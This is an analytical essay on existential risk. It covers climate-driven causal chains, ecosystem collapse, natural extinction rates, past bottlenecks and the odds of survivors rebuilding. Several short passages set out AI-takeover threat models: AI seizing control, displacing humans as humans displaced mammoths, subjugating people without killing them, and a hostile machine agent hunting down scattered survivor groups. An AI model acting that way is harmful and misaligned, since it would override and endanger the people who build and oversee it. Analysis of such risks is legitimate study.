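Some researchers worry that warming could lead to crop failures, then export bans, famine and finally war between nuclear powers. In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) examined how much of such a chain anyone had measured. They went through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards to study how climate change affects people through their food supply. Twenty of these dealt with deaths in conflict, 12 with emigration and nine with starvation. They drew the causes and effects in each study as a diagram, then merged the diagrams into one with 39 variables and 105 links.

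The merged diagram contains 32,000 feedback loops, each a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. This count doesn't measure how strong the loops are. A loop could make a famine much worse or have almost no effect.

The first link, from warming to crop failure, has the most quantitative support. Kemp and colleagues cite a study that estimated the chance of the four leading maize regions all losing more than 10% of their production in the same year. The chance was 7% a year with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. Simultaneous losses would therefore occur in most years at 4°C, but a 10% loss is far from a total failure. Much of the world's maize feeds animals or becomes fuel, and people could eat some of it instead. Rising yields and slower population growth could also offset part of the damage.

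Export bans come next. Governments have often restricted food exports when prices rose, as Russia did with wheat after its 2010 heatwave. It is harder to predict how far such bans would spread if several large exporters lost their harvests at the same time. Kemp and colleagues suggest adapting economists' computer models of financial crises to test how shortages and bans would pass from country to country.

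Scientists know roughly how little food a person can live on, but Richards and colleagues found no similar threshold for the amount of hunger that makes people fight or leave home. Kemp reports that climate change can worsen conflict where government is weak or ethnic divisions are deep, but that nobody knows how this effect would change at higher temperatures. About two-thirds of the 41 studies covered single regions or countries, mostly in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, so they are a poor guide to whether hunger would push major powers into war with each other.

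The link to nuclear war is therefore mostly conjecture. Kemp and colleagues map the places where extreme heat will coincide with unstable government, and mark the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the deadliest germs. India and Pakistan are an obvious concern because both have nuclear weapons and depend on water from the Indus. But the map cannot show how much more likely war becomes, and Kemp and colleagues call the marked sites only a rough proxy for the danger.

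Even the step from famine and conflict to the collapse of a modern society lacks direct evidence. Richards and colleagues found no study that measured it, and they explain that no society has recently collapsed in the sense historians use for ancient ones. They also count emigration as a loss of population, which makes sense for a single country but not for the whole world, because people who flee a famine are still alive elsewhere.

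#### Long chains and many chains

An invented example helps explain why people draw such different conclusions from this evidence. Suppose a chain has five links, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before. The whole chain then has only a 3% chance of happening. But with 20 independent chains like this, the chance that at least one would happen is 47%. Someone who considers how many chains are possible will therefore be much more worried than someone who examines a single chain and finds it far-fetched.

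For extinction, however, the chains are not independent, because each must end with the death of the last survivors. If only one global catastrophe in 10,000 would kill them, the chance of extinction per catastrophe cannot exceed 1 in 10,000, however many routes there are. Kemp's best reply is that several disasters together could make this final step much more likely than any of them would alone. This is reasonable, but he gives no estimate in his chapter of how much more likely.

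### Ecosystems and planetary boundaries

Besides warming the climate, people are clearing forests, degrading soils, overfishing the seas and polluting the environment with chemicals. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, most recently the one for ocean acidification. The report warns that crossing several thresholds could cause most of the planet's ecosystems to collapse rapidly.

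*Planetary Solvency* (Jones, Bedenham and colleagues, 2026), a report for the professional body of British actuaries, says that scientists found three planetary boundaries crossed in 2009, four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. Part of the increase came from better coverage, since scientists had assessed only seven boundaries in 2009 and 2015 but all nine in 2023 and 2025.

A boundary is a cautious limit, and crossing it does not mean that disaster has begun. Kareiva and Carranza found no solid evidence that danger rises sharply at 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, the proposed climate boundary, which the world passed decades ago. They thought that species loss, land clearing, fertiliser run-off and pollution were unlikely to pose existential risks, but that climate change, freshwater shortage and ocean acidification do pose them, because these involve feedbacks and long delays, and threaten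 food and water directly. By "existential", however, they meant the end of civilisation as we know it, even in a single region, which is much less severe than human extinction.

#### Loss of species

Wild species pollinate crops, clean water, keep soil fertile and control pests. If enough of them disappeared, these services could fail, and the failure of one ecosystem might cause others to fail. *Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future* reports that the total mass of land plants has already halved since farming began about 11,000 years ago, and that the land has lost more than 20% of its original biodiversity. Jones and colleagues cite a warning by an intergovernmental panel that about a million species now face extinction, many within decades.

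Over the same 11,000 years the human population grew from a few million to eight billion. This shows that people can thrive while nature declines, but not that they could do so forever. Kareiva and Carranza point out that the experiments linking species loss to weaker ecosystems are small, and typically show that plots with fewer species grow less plant matter. The number of species in any one place often stays about the same, because newcomers replace those that vanish. Kareiva and Carranza could not identify a way that losing even half of the world's species would end civilisation.

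EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* goes further. The group campaigns for biodiversity, so it has no obvious motive to play down the danger. It estimated that each natural service needs between 1 and 20 species, multiplied this by the number of habitat types, and concluded that people could survive with 5,000 to 100,000 species, at most about 1% of the total. The author admits that the estimate is very rough, because it leaves out some services and the species that support the essential ones. That number would also be enough only if the right species survived.

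None of the six worst ecosystem collapses the group could document had spread to neighbouring ecosystems. Areas devastated by volcanoes or wartime herbicides tended to recover within 40 to 80 years. These cases are only partly reassuring, because healthy land nearby could supply new plants and animals, and a worldwide collapse would leave much less of it. The group also cites the Netherlands as a rich country with little nature left, but the Dutch import a great deal of food and animal feed from ecosystems elsewhere.

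#### Soil and pollinators

Jones and colleagues argue that worn-out soil, water shortages and the decline of pollinating insects are already reducing harvests, and that no technology could replace services such as pollination on the scale needed. The argument for extinction is that farming would eventually fail almost everywhere. EcoResilience Initiative replies that farmers can keep depleted soil productive with fertiliser, irrigation and lime, and that half of the world's soil should last at least another thousand years.

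These remedies depend on factories, fuel and trade. A society that had lost its industry would be left with poor soil and no fertiliser, the kind of latent risk that Kemp and colleagues describe. But after a catastrophe that killed 99% of people, the survivors would need only about a hundredth as much food and could farm the best remaining land.

Losing pollinators would mean much less fruit, fewer nuts and vegetables, and more illness from poor diets. People could still get calories from wheat, rice and maize, which do not need insects to pollinate them.

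#### Oxygen and the oceans

EcoResilience Initiative rejects the claim that the death of ocean plankton, which produce a large share of the world's oxygen, would suffocate everyone. It says the air holds enough oxygen to last for hundreds of thousands of years even if all production stopped.

The other claim is that the seas could lose much of the dissolved oxygen that fish need. Kemp and colleagues note that this happened in earlier mass extinctions and could happen again in the long run. Together with acidification and overfishing, it could destroy many fisheries. Kareiva and Carranza say the oceans supply close to 20% of the world's protein. Losing the fisheries would therefore cause terrible hunger in some countries, but most of the world's food would still come from land.

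#### Chemicals that reduce fertility

Pollution could in principle end humanity without killing anyone, by leaving people unable to have children. Kareiva and Carranza accept that abundant evidence links pollution to lower reproductive success, and that a major die-off could follow. They still doubt that people will poison themselves to extinction, because countries tend to clean up their air and water as they grow richer, and local poisonings quickly alert governments to the danger. This argument is weaker for chemicals that act slowly and stay in the environment for decades after a ban.

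Extinction by infertility would also take centuries. If women everywhere had one child on average, the population would roughly halve with each generation. Falling from eight billion to 5,000 would take about 21 generations, or 600 years. In that time people could remove the chemicals or use fertility treatment, and those least affected would have the most children. These defences could fail only if a pollutant sterilised nearly everyone before anyone noticed.

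### What 3°C of warming might cost

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) has published some of the most widely quoted estimates of economic damage. Its report *Planetary Solvency* estimates that the world could lose 50% of its economic output between 2070 and 2090 unless governments change course. According to the University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown*, which announced a tool based on the same work, output could fall by 25% with 2°C of warming by 2050, and more than a billion people could need humanitarian aid.

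IEMA, a professional body for environmental specialists, explains that the 50% figure assumes 3°C of warming by 2100 and comes from a method based on "reverse stress testing". In finance, this means assuming that a firm has failed and working backwards to find possible causes. The actuaries found a wide range of possible losses and thought it prudent to plan for the highest. This is sensible for an insurer that must avoid bankruptcy, but it makes the 50% figure a warning about a bad case rather than a forecast of the most likely one. However, the conventional economic models that the actuaries criticise leave out tipping points and much of the harm to health, so they probably underestimate the losses.

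The effect of losing half the economy also depends on the baseline. Halving today's output per person would return it to roughly its level in 1990, when the world fed more than five billion people. If the actuaries mean half of what a growing economy would otherwise have produced, people might still be richer than they are now. Growth of 2% a year for 55 years would triple output, so half of that would be 1.5 times today's. A sudden fall would do much more harm than a gradual one. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) cites a severe but plausible scenario in which the economy shrinks by 15% to 20% within five years.

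Economic output is a poor guide to how many people a catastrophe would kill. Farming makes up only about 4% of the world economy, so a famine could kill huge numbers of people while barely affecting total output.

The actuaries did not predict four billion deaths at 3°C of warming, although many people believe they did. The number comes from a table in supplementary material from IFoA (2025) that sorts possible outcomes by severity. Its "extreme" row lists more than four billion deaths in one column and 3°C or more of warming by 2050 in another. The institute has since explained that each column is a separate scale, so their appearance in the same row does not mean that the warming would cause the deaths. It made no estimate of deaths because it found too little research on how climate, ecological and social risks would combine to kill people on a large scale.

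Estimates for higher temperatures are mainly individual judgements. The science writer Mark Lynas reviewed the literature and concluded that 4°C could threaten a global collapse and that 5–6°C or more could lead to extinction. Kemp finds this the most convincing of the popular accounts because Lynas relies on geological precedents, but still describes it as one person's guess.

### Climate change as a risk factor

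Climate stress may matter more as a risk factor than as a direct cause of extinction. If it made a nuclear war more likely, or pushed governments to develop AI more recklessly, a list of immediate causes would include the war or the AI but not the climate.

The figures below are invented. In this imaginary century, climate stress has a tiny chance of killing everyone directly, but it raises the chance of extinction through nuclear war by half and through AI by a fifth.

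| Immediate cause | Chance of extinction without climate stress | Chance with climate stress | Fall in total risk if this cause were removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0 | 0.001% | 0.406 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.015 points |
| AI | 2.000% | 2.400% | 2.400 points |
| Total | 2.010% | 2.416% | |

AI is 2,400 times as dangerous as climate change if we count only the immediate causes of extinction, but about six times as dangerous if we measure how much risk would disappear without each cause. Both comparisons are correct. The figures in the last column add up to 2.821 points, which is more than the total risk, because some extinctions need two causes and removing either would prevent them. In those cases, arithmetic can't determine which cause is to blame.

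A government deciding where to spend money should care most about how much risk it can remove, and at what cost. The last column is more useful for this, although preventing all climate stress may be far harder than making AI safer. A researcher who wants to know whether heat and hunger alone could kill everyone should look at the direct figure. Many disputes over whether climate change is an "existential risk" come from using one of these measures to answer a question that calls for the other.

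Nearly all of climate stress's contribution to the risk in this example comes from its assumed effect on AI. Without that effect, removing climate stress would lower the risk by only 0.006 points, even though it would still make nuclear war much less likely to end humanity. A risk factor therefore matters most when it worsens a hazard already likely to kill everyone. People who think AI is very dangerous have the most reason to care whether climate change increases that danger.

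Environmental damage could plausibly raise or lower the risk from AI. Governments facing shortages might cut corners on AI safety, hoping to gain an advantage over rivals or solve their problems quickly. Trust and colleagues worry about "derailment", in which crises leave society too distracted to deal with the causes of climate change. The same distraction could weaken oversight of AI. But a country that had lost a quarter of its economy might build fewer data centres. EcoResilience Initiative considers ecological damage a small risk factor compared with others, though it gives no figure.

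AI can also contribute to environmental catastrophe. In Kemp's story, AI increases energy demand and spreads disinformation before the climate disaster begins, so someone could call it an AI catastrophe as easily as an environmental one.

Timing limits how much climate stress could affect AI. If AI systems become capable of taking control within the next decade, their developers will make the crucial decisions in a world about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, long before it could reach 3°C. By contrast, warming could keep adding to the danger of nuclear war for as long as countries have nuclear weapons.

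## What past disasters and extinctions show

Humans and their ancestors have survived ice ages, asteroid impacts, enormous volcanic eruptions and epidemics. This history is good evidence about natural hazards, because people still face the same ones. It is weaker evidence about man-made warming, which could push the climate beyond anything humans have experienced. It offers little more than analogies for AI.

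### Two million years of survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural risk of extinction could be without making humanity's survival so far implausible. The estimate covers all natural causes together, including any that nobody has identified.

If the risk of extinction is *μ* every year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

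P(survival) = e^(−*μt*)

Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the risk was almost certainly lower. To set a limit, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose a chance of survival that they considered too small to believe and solved for *μ*. With a 10% chance and the two-million-year history of the genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct humans, the result is:

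*μ* = ln(10) / 2,000,000 ≈ 1 in 870,000 a year

| Start of the record | Length in years | Risk is probably below | Risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

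The last column uses a one-in-a-million chance of survival instead of 10%. Over a century, the limits range from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 8,700.

The lowest limit may be slightly too optimistic, so the limits based on our own species are safer. The lowest limit counts the survival of any human lineage as success, although most species of *Homo* died out. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals, about 1 in 560,000 per species per year, is also higher than this limit.

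They fit what geologists know about individual hazards. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Supereruptions may happen every 17,000 years, so *Homo* has probably lived through more than a hundred of them.

#### Only survivors can look back

If humans had died out, nobody would be here to study the record of past disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate how often disasters that could cause human extinction occur.

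Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how large this bias could be. They assumed that a species must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can examine its own past. If the timing of that step depends on chance, the bias is small. Where the risk of extinction is very high, the few species that develop science in time must do so unusually quickly, so they look back on a history much shorter than 200,000 years. Even when the step was assumed to be extremely slow on average, the limits less than doubled.

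The bias becomes severe only if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Any species able to study its past would then have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed development time implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this behaviour became widespread in Europe.

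*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies similar reasoning to disasters that could destroy whole planets. If such disasters were very frequent, almost all intelligent civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did. Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias the estimates at all.

#### Old hazards in a new world

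Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that the survivors in this record lived very differently from people today. A solar storm would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, but it could now damage power grids and satellites. A 1967 storm interfered with an American missile-warning system, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming their radar before an attack. Baum also counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space prompted some military reaction. A germ that once wiped out an isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, might now reach every continent.

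Most of these examples concern the collapse of civilisation. Baum is right that the ancient record is of little use for judging that risk, since civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. The objection is weaker for extinction. A long power cut would do much less harm to the hundreds of millions of people who still grow most of their own food. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone only if modern conditions had made the danger at least 14 times worse, and perhaps 870 times, in which case most of the risk would be man-made.

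Nobody in this debate thinks the limits apply to hazards that people have created. Baum's simple formula puts the yearly risk from a hazard that has not struck in *n* years at roughly 1/(3*n*). For 200,000 years this is 1 in 600,000. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, it is 1 in 231. A two-year-old technology would get 1 in 6, even if it were harmless. With so short a record, survival rules out only dangers that would have killed everyone almost immediately. There is no record for an AI able to take over the world, because none has existed yet.

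### The Toba eruption

The eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest of the past 2.6 million years. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that it had caused a "volcanic winter" and nearly wiped out our species. In one later climate model, the world cooled by 8–17°C.

Most of the newer evidence points to a much milder event. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) examines mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A dark layer and a light layer form in the mud each year, and a 0.3 mm layer of Toba ash marks the eruption. The light layers consist mostly of microscopic algae that bloom when cool, windy weather stirs up nutrients from deeper water. The first light layer after the ash is thick, which suggests a cold, dry season, but the layers soon become thinner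 again. Park and colleagues conclude that the drought lasted less than two years and that the eruption cooled the region by at most about 0.5°C. They think the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa.

People elsewhere may have suffered more. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, report that people lived in northern India before and after the eruption, although the region was much closer to the volcano. But *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in human occupation of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba may have helped to wipe out the population there. A gap of 20,000 years is hard to attribute to one eruption, especially as other evidence suggests that Arabia's climate was hostile during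 that period.

The milder account makes it less likely that an eruption could kill everyone. But if Toba barely cooled Africa, the survival of people there does not show that humans can live through a severe volcanic winter.

### The disputed bottleneck

An earlier crisis may have come much closer to wiping out our ancestors. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that their ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been larger, since it also included children and adults who left no descendants.

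The method, called FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants are rare, common or in between, then looks for a population history that would produce this pattern. But different histories can produce almost the same pattern. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline that matched the pattern closely. When they gave FitCoal the pattern from this history, it wrongly found a severe bottleneck. Two other methods, which use more of the information in the genome, recovered roughly the right history. Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, also found that a model with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it.

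The original team and its collaborators replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used ten billion simulations to show that FitCoal calculates these patterns more accurately than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their alternative. FitCoal also detected a simulated bottleneck that mushi missed. These results are a good defence against the charge that FitCoal is inaccurate, but a method that detects real bottlenecks can still report false ones, which was the critics' main complaint.

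The critics had also pointed out that the 2023 study found the bottleneck only in African populations. Other populations split from them less than 100,000 years ago, so a bottleneck 900,000 years ago should appear in everyone's genome. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

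Estimates of the number of ancestors can also mislead if those ancestors did not form a single population. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, infer that our ancestors split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago and rejoined about 300,000 years ago. In methods that assume a single population, such a split can appear as a change in population size. They did find a strong bottleneck in the population that contributed more of our ancestry, but it came soon after the split, long before the disputed bottleneck.

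Even if the 2023 result is right, other humans were alive at the time. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* notes that fossils from around the world suggest any crash was limited in reach. A real bottleneck would also be encouraging, because a population of this size would have lasted for 117,000 years. That is evidence about the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to persist.

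### Epidemics in the Americas

The closest historical case to the loss of nearly everyone across a large part of the world is the death of most indigenous people in the Americas after 1492. Over the next century or so, smallpox, measles and other diseases that Europeans brought, together with war, enslavement and hunger, killed about 90% of the indigenous population. The figure is uncertain because nobody counted the population beforehand. If about 60 million people lived there in 1492, roughly six million remained.

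No single disease killed 90% of Indigenous Americans, but three successive epidemics that each killed 54% would have had the same effect. Although some communities disappeared, others survived across both continents while they had little immunity and were also facing conquest. This suggests that even repeated epidemics are unlikely to reach the last few people in a large, scattered population. It is weaker evidence about an engineered pathogen, which, unlike smallpox, could be designed to kill as many people as possible.

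### Mass extinctions

The fossil record contains five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that, if 13 smaller ones are included, mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. The worst came about 252 million years ago, when huge eruptions in Siberia released carbon dioxide, the planet warmed by roughly 10°C and much of the ocean lost its oxygen. More than 80% of marine species died out. The most recent major one came 66 million years ago, when an asteroid about 10 km wide threw up enough dust and soot to darken the sky. About three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except some birds.

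The asteroid's worst effects came within months or years, whereas the warming caused by the Siberian eruptions took thousands or tens of thousands of years. Today's warming is much slower than an impact winter but very fast compared with past volcanic warming. The 5–6°C of warming about 56 million years ago averaged 0.1–0.2°C a century, while the world is now warming by more than 0.2°C a decade. Short bursts of change are hard to detect in ancient rocks, so the earlier warming may sometimes have been faster than its average.

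Rapid warming is a serious problem for forests and coral reefs, which can move only slowly, but people can move, build shelters and change their crops within a generation. During the warming 56 million years ago, many species on the deep sea floor died out, but primates, the group that includes humans, spread across the northern continents.

The species that survived mass extinctions tended to live over a wide area and eat many kinds of food. After the asteroid, being small also helped, and few land animals heavier than about 25 kg survived. Humans are large and breed slowly, which counts against them, but they are extremely numerous, live almost everywhere and can eat almost anything. *Extinction of the human species* adds that humans can learn about a threat and respond to it better than any earlier species could.

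People are now causing extinctions. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, while the natural rate would have produced nine between 1900 and 2050. The current rate is alarming, but the losses are under 2% of the 29,400 species in the study, far below those of a major mass extinction. At the same pace, losing three-quarters of the species would take nearly 5,000 years, although the pace could increase.

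The record contains little direct evidence about human survival in a hotter world. People lived through ice ages in which the planet was at least 5°C colder than before industrialisation, but *Homo* has probably never lived in a world 3°C warmer. Fossils show that many mammals survived such heat, but not whether eight billion people who depend on farming would avoid famine or war, or what the survivors would do afterwards.

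### Species displaced by people

The extinctions most relevant to worries about AI are the ones humans caused as they spread. By about 10,000 years ago, roughly two-thirds of the genera of mammals heavier than 44 kg had disappeared, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Climate change contributed in some places, but many losses followed the arrival of people. In New Zealand, people wiped out all the moa, giant flightless birds, within about 200 years of settling there. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction.

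Humans prevailed over mammoths, which were stronger, because humans could plan, cooperate and invent weapons. Hunting for food and taking over land were enough to wipe them out, without any hatred or intent to do so. By analogy, AI systems that became much more capable than people might take over the resources people need, and human extinction could be a side effect.

Africa kept more of its large mammals than most other continents, perhaps because they had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt to them. People might have only a few years to adapt to a much more capable AI, which makes the comparison more worrying.

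There are two reasons to doubt the analogy between mammoths facing humans and humans facing AI. Humans evolved to compete for food and territory, whereas people design and train AI systems, which may not have the same goals. Mammoths also had no control over whether humans appeared, but people can study AI systems before releasing them, restrict what they can do or decide not to build them. Competition between companies and governments may make this harder.

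Being less capable than humans has not doomed most species. Rats have thrived around people, and cattle are far more numerous than they would be without farming. Neanderthals died out, but they had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry some of their DNA. A more capable newcomer can also take control without killing everyone. Indigenous Americans survived conquest, but most lost their land and their power to govern themselves. If AI treated people similarly, the result could be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

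The past gives no usable probability that AI will cause human extinction, because the proportion of species that humans have wiped out depends heavily on which species are counted. Humans wiped out about two-thirds of the genera of large mammals, but under 2% of vertebrate species since 1900, and nothing in the fossil record shows which group people would resemble.

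## Whether survivors could repopulate the Earth and rebuild

Early humans survived many hardships, but we cannot infer from their history how people who depend on supermarkets and power stations would manage without them. To repopulate the Earth, survivors of a catastrophe would need food and enough partners to avoid inbreeding. They would need much more to rebuild industry, and might never do so even if they spread across the whole planet.

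### Three imagined catastrophes

One of the most detailed attempts to work out what would happen is Rodriguez's long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. She imagined three catastrophes in which civilisation had collapsed worldwide for more than six months, and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Her verdict on extinction |
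|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Pandemic | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Nuclear war | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

She attached numbers to these phrases, and one reader of the post gave the range for "very unlikely" as 1% to 10%. Near the end, she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the third case. Another reader pointed out that this looks like a slip, since she writes "fairly unlikely" in both her summary and her final judgement.

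Much depends on what she calls the "grace period", which is how long survivors could live on leftover supplies. Several billion people would use up the available supplies in a few months to a year. A reader estimates that the world's food stocks last about six months at the end of the calendar year, but only about three just before the northern harvest. With 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years. That many people would eat about as much in a decade as the world now eats in nine hours, so their problem would be reaching the food before it spoiled.

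During the grace period, people could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many already know how, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez acknowledges some discouraging precedents, such as the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or so explorers slowly died in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit lived well. But she found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge such explorers had lacked. Mastering a skill while hungry is much harder than reading about it, but humanity could survive even if most groups of beginners failed.

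Her account of the mildest case has drawn the most criticism. If civilisation did collapse after half the population had died, she would expect fighting over food to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running. Another replied that during such a deadly pandemic workers might stay at home, and the army could not replace them. The dispute is about whether billions more would die, and neither reader thought extinction was likely.

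In the most severe case, she expects droughts, disease and other shocks to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades. She also guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe does no damage to infrastructure or the climate. These two views are consistent only if people who have survived for decades are much hardier than people who have just lost everything. That is plausible, because by then they would know how to feed themselves, but the margin for error is smaller than "fairly unlikely" suggests. Her estimate also supports the forecasters who count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, since she would expect a group that small to die out.

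Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She reports spending five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, and about an hour on whether 800,000 survivors could withstand natural shocks. Her conclusions are therefore informed guesses, and her calculations are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### Separate groups and common causes

One of these calculations tests how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose the survivors live in *n* separate groups, each with a probability *p* of dying out. If the fate of one group has no bearing on the fate of any other, then:

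P(every group dies out) = *p*^*n*

The table applies this to 8 million survivors, with a 99% chance that any given group dies out.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.99^800, about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.99^80, about 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 0.99^8, about 92% |

Large groups look dangerous here only because the calculation assumes that every group has a 99% chance of dying out, whatever its size. A group of 100,000 should be harder to wipe out than a group of 10,000. If it were exactly as hardy as ten independent groups of 10,000, its chance of dying out would be 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the chance that all 80 such groups died out would return to 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez makes a similar allowance when she considers 800,000 survivors. She would put the chance of dying out at no more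 than 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. The chance that every group died out would then be at most about 1 in 5,000 for 80 groups of 10,000 and about 17% for eight groups of 100,000.

The weak point is independence, as she acknowledges. Some events could reach every group at once. Let *c* be the probability of a common cause that kills all of them. If it does not happen, which has a probability of 1 − *c*, the groups face their separate dangers as before:

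P(extinction) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

| Number of groups (*p* = 99%) | No common cause | *c* = 0.1% | *c* = 1% | *c* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 50.3% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 1.03% | 10.03% |
| 8,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Adding groups shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the risk can never fall below *c*. With 800 groups, a 1% chance of a common cause makes extinction about 32 times as likely as it would be with no common cause.

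Environmental disasters and hostile agents may differ most in the size of *c*. A volcanic or nuclear winter would chill the whole planet, but some coasts and islands would stay much milder than the continental interiors, and people could escape the worst of the cold by moving there. A hostile agent, whether human or machine, could keep searching after destroying 799 of 800 groups. Scattering would help against such an agent only if the agent lacked the means or the motive to find everyone.

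Conditions shared by all the surviving groups can also raise the risk of extinction without killing everyone outright. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world after the catastrophe is so harsh that each group has a 99.9% chance of dying out, and a 90% chance that it is milder and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. If there are 800 groups, the probability that all of them die out in the harsh world is 0.999^800, or 45%, so the overall risk of extinction is 10% of that, about 4.5%. The simple formula would give a risk of practically zero if it used a group's average chance of dying out, which is about 91%. Nobody knows how hard life after a collapse would be, and the same conditions would affect many groups at once, so the very small probabilities in such calculations are hard to trust, even when no single event could kill everyone.

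### How few people are enough

A group can also be too small to last, even if it has plenty of food. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes. A commenter on her post traces the range to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who took 100 as a working figure because groups of about 70 people seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. Rodriguez herself gives the example of the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

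These examples are encouraging, but they come only from groups that succeeded, because small groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. The founders of the Ashkenazi population also lived among millions of other Europeans, who grew food and traded with them, while the last survivors of a global catastrophe would have no such neighbours.

Conservation biologists often give higher figures, up to several thousand for many animal species. Part of the reason is that they don't count heads in the same way. They use the "effective" population, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. With *m* men and *f* women having children, it is roughly:

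effective population = 4*mf* / (*m* + *f*)

A community of 500 men and 500 women has an effective population of 1,000. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Rodriguez's old joke is that if most survivors came from submarines, there might be 99 men for every woman. A thousand people in that ratio would have an effective population of only about 40. Unequal family sizes and children who never become parents also reduce the effective population, so reaching 500 may require a few thousand people.

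In each generation, a population loses a share of its genetic variety equal to 1 divided by twice its effective size. An effective population of 50 loses 1% a generation, or nearly 10% over ten generations, while one of 500 loses 0.1% a generation. An old rule of thumb in conservation holds that an effective population of 50 avoids the worst inbreeding in the short run, but that a species needs 500 to keep its ability to adapt. Survivors who multiplied quickly would lose much less variety, because the loss per generation shrinks as the population grows.

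The estimates also differ because they measure different things. As a reader pointed out, Rodriguez uses the term for genetics alone and treats storms, epidemics and famines separately. Biologists usually include these, along with chance events such as a run of years in which few girls are born. They must also choose how long the population should last and with what probability. A group with a good chance of lasting a century may be too small to have a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years. Falling below the minimum makes extinction more likely, but not certain.

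#### Finding other survivors

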